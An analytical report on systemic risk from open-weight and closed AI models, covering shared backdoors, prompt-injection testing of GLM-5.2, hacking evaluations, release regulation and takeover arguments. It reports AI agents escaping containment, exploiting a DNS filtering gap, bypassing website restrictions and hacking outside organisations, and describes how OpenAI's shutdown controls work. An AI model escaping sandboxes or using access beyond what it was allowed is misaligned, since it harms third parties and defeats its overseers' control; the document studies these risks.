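Derivatives tend to inherit their base model's weaknesses to adversarial inputs, and they can inherit a backdoor too. A shared flaw can make widespread failure much more likely without changing the expected number of failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an AI agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. The expected number of failures is ten, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of more than 30 is below one in ten million. If they all depend on one flaw in a shared base model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 agents fail.

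Such a failure could grow without limit only if several conditions held. The same attack would have to work on derivatives that people have since fine-tuned and quantized, attackers would need a way to reach most of them, and the agents would have to control something important. The damage would also have to be complete, or able to spread by itself, before the owners switched the agents off. This last condition seems the hardest to meet, because a company can disconnect its own copy in an afternoon without anyone else's cooperation, even though nobody can recall every copy of a flawed model.

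The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how easily attackers could hijack agents built on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When a program searched for new attacks, it needed more attempts for GLM-5.2 than for other open models, but fewer than for American closed ones. Someone who has the weights can run such a search in private for as long as they like, and test the attack before using it.

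So far, open models look more useful to attackers as tools than as targets. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions researchers who found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Every user of those releases shares the flaw, which is the monoculture problem in ordinary software. Firefox's makers can send a repair to nearly all of them within days, but a base model's developer has no way to send one to the people who run its derivatives.

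### How far open models trail closed ones

All three routes become more plausible as open models improve, so it matters how long they take to match the best closed ones. Evaluators usually measure this lag by taking the best open model's score and finding how long ago a closed model first reached it. The main estimates come from Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

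| Evaluator | Date | Subject | Best open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average of several | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
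| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's general estimates are longer than Epoch's, probably in part because CAISI uses some unpublished tests. A model can do well on a public test because its training data contained similar problems. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between two of Anthropic's recent models for coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than an older Anthropic model on an unpublished CAISI programming test.

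A model's ranking can also depend on the test. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it came behind both on a test of turning vulnerabilities into attacks. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by October Epoch ranked it as the top open-weight model for hacking.

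The gap in months between closed and open models doesn't predict when the next advance will reach open models, especially after a sudden jump. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether Kimi K3 had caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American closed models reached step 28.5.

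Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which the leading closed models did about 20 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms, so the network result applies to small, badly protected companies. It also assumes that the attacker already has a way in.

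TechInformed reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company that made Kimi K3, has since published the model's weights. A model that can break into weakly defended networks without human direction, though not yet reliably, can therefore no longer be recalled. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on another set of long hacking tasks. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of them. Closed models began to solve them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months, but the closed models are still much better at continuing an attack after setbacks.

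Attackers may be able to make up for some of this by making more attempts. AISI spent about $85 on each long attempt with Anthropic's models and estimated that an attempt of the same length with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, although DeepSeek's model gets less far in each.

AISI treats the gap between closed models and their open equivalents as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before everyone has an equivalent without safeguards. Closed release then works rather like a trial plot for the later open release. Four to seven months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but very short for building vaccine factories or passing a law on who may order synthetic DNA.

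### Marginal risk and a series of small steps

The standard objection to restricting a model's release is that the release would add little to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this objection into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Analysts should identify a specific threat, establish how large it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, and only then look for evidence of what open models add. They should also ask how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. By this standard, most of the studies reviewed had not shown how much risk open models added. Sexual deepfakes were an exception, with considerable added risk.

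The right question about any one release is whether it adds risk beyond that of the models already available. If three equally capable models are already available, blocking a fourth protects nobody. Wallace and colleagues relied on this reasoning for gpt-oss, finding that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well.

The trouble is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Let $r_0$ be the risk before any of the releases and $r_i$ the risk after the $i$th. The marginal risks add up to the whole increase:

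$$(r_1-r_0)+(r_2-r_1)+\dots+(r_n-r_{n-1}) = r_n-r_0.$$

Each release can add little enough risk to be approved even when the total added risk is too high. If each new model is 5% more capable than the best open model before it, the twentieth will be about 2.7 times as capable as the model they started from. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also assessing absolute risk, so that a series of releases can't reach a dangerous level through increases that each look small.

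How fast small chances accumulate depends on how they are related. Suppose developers make 50 releases, each with a 1% chance of leading to disaster. If the chances are independent, the formula for repeated exposure gives

$$1-0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

Suppose instead that the danger of all 50 releases depends on one unknown fact, such as whether models of this kind give a novice enough help to complete the laboratory work, and that there is a 1% chance that they do. Then either all the releases are dangerous or none is, and the chance that at least one is dangerous stays near 1%.

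Successive models of similar ability are much closer to the second case. Their developers use much the same training text and often distil from the same teacher models, and the same small number of would-be attackers can use each release. If the first 49 made no difference, another one like them probably won't either. The same goes for derivatives, so the 170,000 descendants of Qwen are far from being 170,000 independent risks. Even at a fixed level of ability, though, the risk accumulates over time, because new people can try every year with the same files.

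But models become more capable over time, and a shared uncertainty can then be worse than independent ones. Suppose disaster becomes possible at some unknown level of capability, equally likely to be any of the next 100 equal steps, and each release climbs one step. Every release depends on the same unknown threshold, and each starts with a 1% chance of being the one that reaches it, but the chance that one of the first 50 does is 50%. A record of safe releases is not very reassuring, because after 49 of them the threshold must be among the remaining 51 steps, and the chance that the 50th release reaches it has risen to about 2%.

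The threshold may not exist, or may lie far beyond anything developers will build, and the figures shrink in proportion to how likely that is. A developer can also argue that somebody else will take the same step in a few months, so holding back only delays it. That is true for each developer individually, and every developer can make the same argument. Steps in capability and years of exposure are therefore a better basis for estimating the total risk than the number of releases.

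### Whether dangerous models should stay closed

Some people think a dangerous capability is reason enough not to publish a model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, who says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A developer can publish private weights later but can never take back published ones, which is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. AISI, which also uses open models in its own research, says that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

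Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks this neglects the defenders. A system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and Hugging Face itself used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos calls the point overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Both seem to be right about different harms. A software repair, once made, can be copied with almost no effort, so giving everyone a good tool for finding flaws may favour defenders in the long run, even if slow organisations such as hospitals suffer first. Pathogens are much harder to defend against, because scientists have to develop a vaccine, factories have to make it, and nurses have to give it to billions of people one at a time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

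AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It points to barriers outside the model, such as banks that block suspicious payments and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. It also says that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". Hong's trial of models from that summer is compatible with this claim for novices in a laboratory, but the claim is out of date for hacking. Anyone who accepts the ruin argument will reply that confident evidence of the worst harms would arrive at the same time as the harms.

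In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of this comes from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID, which he says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths, so the estimate must also depend on a higher chance or on worse pandemics, and he does stress that the distribution has a heavy tail. He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are worth that much.

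He still thinks that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. His main fear is that far more powerful AI systems will later take control from humans, and he puts the chance of this at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and alter capable models, and let the public see what AI can do. Both might make a takeover less likely. He puts expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

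The stakes are so unequal that the argument would hold even if the figure of 100,000 were ten times too low. It depends almost entirely on whether openness lowers the risk of takeover at all, which is uncertain. Greenblatt himself notes that open models also help outsiders advance AI in general, which he thinks is probably bad. One commenter on the post objects that safety researchers mostly work with small open models and hardly use the largest, so developers could get most of the benefit by publishing only the small ones. Another worries about states such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a leading model but might be able to retrain one.

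If Greenblatt is right, keeping the weights private also carries a chance of ruin, so Neil Manson's objection to the ruin argument applies here. Choosing between releasing the weights and keeping them private requires estimating which chance is larger, and treating ruin as an infinite loss was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for release, which he calls "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he says a company that released a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he advises people who worry about takeover not to use their political capital to oppose release. His case would be weaker if outside researchers had better access to closed models, because openness would then add less. He also wants companies to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third, and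 to press for much stricter screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and replicate on their own. He also expects the danger from biological weapons to rise sharply once models can help invent new ones. A model that could replicate by itself would carry the takeover risk that openness was meant to reduce, and publishing it would let anyone with enough hardware create that risk by running it.

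## Whether closed models are any less systemic

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people use the model through an app or a paid API. The developer can therefore patch the model, restrict it or switch it off, which nobody can do once a model's weights are published. But a bad change to a popular closed model may reach hundreds of millions of people at once. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, reached them without a download.

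### One crop and one blight

Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of monoculture with the potato famine. Irish farmers in the 1840s grew potatoes by planting pieces of old potatoes, so all the plants of a variety were clones, and the poor depended largely on one variety, the Lumper. When a blight arrived in 1845, nearly every plant it landed on was susceptible, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. In a more varied crop, some plants might have resisted the blight, which would have slowed its spread and left people something to eat.

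No gene had to escape for that crop to fail, so a closed model can create the same danger as an open one.

A simultaneous failure can also do more damage than the same number of failures spread over time. Taleb and colleagues point out that one big stone hurts more than pebbles with the same total weight. A hospital that loses its AI triage system can send some patients to its neighbours, but not if every hospital in the country loses the system on the same morning. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware have different versions and update them when they choose, so their failures are more likely to be spread out.

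So far, most sudden failures of closed services have been brief. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. A scheduling fault in March 2026 affected several models for about half an hour (OpenAI, 2026). Pulsetic (2026), an outage tracker, lists errors across ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex that lasted almost two hours on 3 September. OpenAI could fix each problem centrally.

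An outage is easy to notice, whereas slightly worse medical advice isn't. Suppose a model has $N$ users, a fault seriously harms a fraction $r$ of them each day, and the operator takes $T$ days to notice and fix it. The number of people harmed is

$$NrT.$$

If a model has 500 million users, a fault that affects one in a million of them per day will affect 1,500 people in three days or about 180,000 in a year. The operator can keep $T$ short, but only if somebody notices the fault.

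### Different models with the same mistakes

Relying on several models should help. Taleb and colleagues recommend a simple rule from investing, which is to divide exposure equally among $n$ sources of risk so that no single failure is fatal. They add that it works best when the sources are uncorrelated. If the models' errors are equally large and each pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ models is as good as averaging

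$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, closed models from three rival companies, on 568 questions. The correlation averaged 0.77 and stayed about the same when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1.3. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

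Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

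More accurate models made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and designs. The exams may partly explain this. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model that chose the right answer appear to make the same error.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of taking a vote among several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

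Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants in their own ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, the figure would be 75%. Some of this agreement between models is reasonable, since firms that judge well should agree about a weak applicant. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to try.

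Sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the alternatives, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved. A simple example shows how. Two firms hire in random order from a pool with one outstanding applicant. An algorithm ranks that person first 80% of the time and a human recruiter does so 60% of the time. Otherwise the person is far down the list. If both firms use the algorithm, they share one list, and the chance that either hires the outstanding applicant is 80%. If each uses its own recruiter, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance is

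$$1-0.4^2 = 84\%.$$

Each firm still has a reason to choose the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, it has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant with the algorithm and a 36% chance with a recruiter. If its rival uses a recruiter, the chances are 56% with the algorithm and 42% with a recruiter. So both firms choose the algorithm, and each has a 40% chance instead of the 42% it would have if both used recruiters.

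The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper bound on welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. These studies give good reasons to want more varied models, but a bounded loss in hiring is far from ruin. Models that miss the same exam questions don't necessarily share a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a bad update to one company's model leaves its rivals' models running.

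### Variety in use and variety in weights

Much of the extra variety that open models seem to offer over a few closed services consists of the same weights in different packages. Longpre and colleagues found that 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models to run on home computers. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% and Qwen's had 4.6%.

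Longpre's group can credit each download either to the account that uploaded the model or to the developer of its base. The choice can change the apparent concentration of the market, which they measure by squaring each share and adding the squares. If ten derivatives have 10% of downloads each, the index is 0.10. If seven of the ten come from one base model and the other three from separate ones, counting by base gives

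$$0.7^2 + 3\times 0.1^2 = 0.52.$$

The first number describes variety in use, and the second describes variety in weights. Qwen's dominance among new derivatives suggests low variety in weights, although models in the Qwen family don't all have the same weights. Variety in use protects people from a flaw that arose in one derivative, but much less from a flaw inherited from the base model.

Separate base models also reduce shared errors, but less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that on the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture raised the rate of matching errors by about 8 percentage points and a shared company by about 7. Pairs of models that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Similar training text and distillation from the same closed models probably explain some of this.

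Closed models can also share a hidden ancestor. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong (about 22% of the exam). Kim's group knew of no publicly stated link between them, and outsiders can't compare the weights to check.

### What an operator's control is worth

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two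 and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI had added safeguards shortly before this. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that the company had new tools to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if the teams could not resolve the alert in time. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the argument that the work was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI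 did not resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping its research models, which it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a model produces its output through a series of requests to a central engine, which checks whether the job still has permission to run. Once the monitoring system has marked a job as stopped, the engine refuses its requests, though this can take up to 35 seconds because the engine keeps recent permissions in temporary storage.

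If Control Room breaks or somebody tampers with it, the engine refuses every request by default. A single fault could therefore halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, but people would lose only working time. A system that let models keep running when it broke would be much more dangerous. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has ways to take a model offline.

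The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or the monitoring software, decides to stop the job. If Control Room had worked as described in September and the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a halt, the run would have ended less than 20 minutes after the model got out, rather than nearly three hours after. Almost all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem.

OpenAI also shelved a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter article, says researchers had found risks serious enough to stop the launch. Testing can therefore prevent a release, but the developer of an open model can also decide not to publish it, so closed deployment has an advantage only once people are using the model.

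The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after finding a problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from the summer of 2026, describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, used what it had learned to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could still have improved its next model, but it could not have withdrawn this one.

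### How closed control fails

An operator can completely stop a closed model only if no one else has a copy. Thieves who copy the weights can run them as freely as a published model, and the operator may not know. Theft matters most while a model is well ahead of the open ones, a lead that usually lasts months. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, it would be about 2.5% over a six-month lead. Once the lead is gone, a thief would gain less from stealing the weights than from downloading a similar open model.

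Even a model that never leaves its operator's servers can act on other people's computers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that in internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face announced the attack while the model behind it was still unknown, and that OpenAI admitted responsibility afterwards.

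In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but the authorities only learned of it in September, according to TechSpot. TechSpot also reported that Anthropic had admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. In October, Anthropic reported further cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. The known damage was limited, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed anyone's medical records. But in each case the model had already acted on someone else's system before its developer intervened.

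The operator must also be willing to stop. A pause costs money and gives rivals time to catch up, and the company that profits from a model usually also decides whether it is too dangerous to run. OpenAI did stop, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. An operator with less money or a less visible problem might continue.

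Central control creates a further danger that published weights mostly avoid. Anyone who gains control of the operator's systems, whether a hacker, an employee or a government, could change the model for every user at once, for example by inserting a backdoor or making it give slanted advice. Users would have no older copy to return to or compare it with. Tampering with an open model's official files affects later downloads, but people who already have the weights keep the original.

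### The comparison under the harm test

| | Can anyone stop the source? | Can one failure reach everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | No, once other people have copies | Not usually through the model itself, but it can if many derivatives share a flaw or one user makes something that spreads |
| Closed model | Yes, if the operator has the only copies, notices the problem and is willing to act | Yes, every user of that model can be affected at once |

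If a published model can cause a harm that spreads, that risk lasts as long as the files survive, because nobody can stop the model. Under the ruin argument, this calls for strict precaution only if the harm would lead to ruin.

An open model's failures are more likely to stay local, because its users run different versions and each can disconnect their own. The ruin test therefore depends on the exceptions where the damage spreads by itself, such as a pathogen made with a model's help.

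A closed model's failure can reach far more people directly, but wide reach alone doesn't make a harm systemic. If a model gives millions of people the same bad medical advice, the result is many local harms with a common cause. Scale can still make a risk systemic. Taleb and colleagues accept this for nuclear energy, tolerating small amounts but applying strict precaution to large ones. If one model helped to run most of a country's hospitals, banks and power stations, a failure in all of them could set off further failures, whether the model was open or closed.

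An operator can stop a closed model, which is a good reason to use ordinary risk management for harms that develop more slowly than the operator can respond. But stopping the model gives no protection when the damage continues without it. Switching it off would not end an epidemic it had helped somebody start, or delete copies it had already made of itself elsewhere. The strongest closed models are also months ahead of the open ones, so a danger that depends on capability would probably appear first in a closed developer's systems.

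## What a precautionary rule on release would require

Suppose a model's weights met the ruin test, so that publishing them carried a real chance of harm that would spread until the whole system was beyond recovery. Under the rule Taleb and colleagues propose, nobody could publish the weights without scientific near-certainty that it was safe. The developer would have to supply the proof, and no expected benefit could make up for a gap in it.

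They also favour "boundaries, barriers and separations" that stop harm from spreading, or ending the dangerous activity, over adding something new to counteract it. Withholding the weights fits this advice, as does making DNA suppliers check their orders, which puts a barrier between a model's advice and a pathogen. Publishing a strong model so that defenders can use it doesn't fit, and neither does Greenblatt's case for open release, which accepts one chance of catastrophe to reduce another.

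Taleb and colleagues don't want the rule applied to every harm. They compare treating a local harm as ruin to having dangerous surgery for a benign growth. By their reasoning, sexual deepfakes call for ordinary law and policing, however strict.

### What could count as proof

The developer's proof of safety would have to cover every derivative that others could make from the published weights, possibly with tools that don't exist yet. Past experience would be little help, because Taleb and colleagues give weight to a record without harm only if it is very long, and a model can't build up a long public record until somebody has published it.

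They do accept analysis of whether a harm could spread, and for most models that would be enough. For example, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search can't help anyone make a virus. The rule would therefore matter mainly for the strongest models, and nobody can yet supply the proof for those. OpenAI came closest when it attacked its own gpt-oss, but it concluded only that the model fell below a danger level that OpenAI itself had set.

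It is also unclear who should judge the evidence. Taleb and colleagues object that American food regulators rely on assurances from Monsanto and similar companies. They also think biologists' expertise no more qualifies them to judge a long series of small risks than carpenters' expertise qualifies them to judge roulette. So the developer would have to prove safety, but its own studies and its experts' opinions would count for little. A workable rule would need independent testers. The American and British government institutes that test models could do some of this work, but they measure what a model can do, which falls well short of certifying that it is safe.

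### How governments authorise engineered crops

The EU's main law on releasing engineered organisms, Directive 2001/18, invokes the precautionary principle in its first article. A company starts with small trials and can loosen containment only if the earlier stage went well. To sell a plant, it must submit an environmental risk assessment of that plant, including indirect and long-term effects, and a plan for monitoring it afterwards. Consent lasts at most ten years, and then the company must reapply. A national government that obtains new evidence of risk can provisionally ban the plant. Since 2015, governments have also been able to refuse cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and 17 of the 28 member states soon did.

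This rule is much milder than the ruin argument, because regulators may approve an engineered crop whose risks they consider acceptable. In practice, it has come close to a ban on growing them. For more than a decade, the only engineered crop EU farmers have grown commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. National governments vote on applications and often reach no majority either way, which leaves the decision to the European Commission. The EU still imports large amounts of engineered soy for animal feed.

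The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty with more than 170 parties, covers trade in living engineered organisms. Before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment, the importing country must receive notice and agree. It has 270 days to decide, and silence doesn't count as consent. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and it may make the exporter pay for the risk assessment. The United States, the largest grower of engineered crops, has not joined.

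American regulators mostly regulate engineered crops under older laws. The Department of Agriculture asks whether a crop is a plant pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates plants that produce pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration invites companies to consult it about food safety. No one has a general duty to monitor a crop once the Department of Agriculture has deregulated it, which is how landowners in Oregon ended up responsible for the bentgrass.

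Regulators could apply some of this to models by assessing each one separately and widening access in stages. But withdrawing consent protects people only if it removes the product. Withdrawal could remove a crop like StarLink maize but not bentgrass, and published weights are more like bentgrass. The Cartagena Protocol also relies on a country being able to refuse a shipment at the border, and a download doesn't go through a border check.

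### Rules that already cover published weights

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of most open models from much of the technical documentation it requires for general-purpose models. To qualify, a model must be free of charge, and its licence must let anyone use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

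The Act requires the developers of the largest models to manage risks, but not to prove that their models are safe. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The developer of an open model could comply by deleting its own files, but the copies other people had already downloaded would remain.

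Derivatives mostly fall outside these duties. In guidance from July 2025, the Commission said that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with duties covering the modification, if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

This spares hobbyists from rules meant for large companies, but it is a poor measure of danger. O'Brien's group used 305 million tokens to try to teach their filtered model the missing biology, compared with 550 billion in the original training. A model of a given size needs about the same computing per token in both cases, so the attempt took about 0.06% of the original computing, or one six-hundredth of the threshold. Merging two models requires no training.

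In the United States, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them. It found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later. The ruin argument would instead require evidence of safety before release. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report, and that summer his administration's AI plan encouraged open models.

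The Commerce Department issued an export rule on the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to one foreign customer, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Enforcing a ban

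On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download, and advertised its borderless access, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and security.

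That summer, officials considered restricting Chinese open models directly. Lawfare reports that the options included trade restrictions on Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. In Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions. By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

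The administration did set up a voluntary safety review for leading models, but it reportedly left out open ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exclusion makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy argues that the successor should face the same scrutiny even if its weights are published. He wants a ban on models that fail, enforced through cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. He argues that governments ban guns and child abuse images to good effect, even though these also circulate illegally.

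He is right that a ban would drive away most ordinary users. But he overstates how much an attacker depends on those companies, since people shared the first LLaMA weights through BitTorrent, without a central host. If a ban deterred four out of five groups that would otherwise try to make a pathogen with a model's help, it might cut the added risk by about 80%. That would be a great success by the standards of ordinary risk management, but it falls well short of near-certainty, and the remaining group would probably be the most determined.

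Controls on computing power affect the largest models most, because few people can run them at home. An American rule from November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. New rules also limit remote access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Such measures can slow the training of new models and the use of existing large ones, but they do little about a model that runs on a home computer.

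Free-speech law is another obstacle in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and must act quickly. The ruin argument would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, because a precautionary rule would make the developer prove that a model is safe, however long that took. However, courts might treat weights more like machinery than like films, since nobody can read them and they do things when someone runs them.

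### One country's rule and another's developers

A country can keep most of an engineered crop out of its fields by refusing it, but refusing a model achieves much less because one country's approval makes the weights available everywhere. If regulators in ten countries each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40%. Shared tests would make regulators more likely to make the same mistakes, bringing the figure closer to 5%, but every country would then depend on those tests.

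China's regulator is now the most important one for open weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi called for both more open source and stronger controls. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, possibly including a ban on publishing them, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

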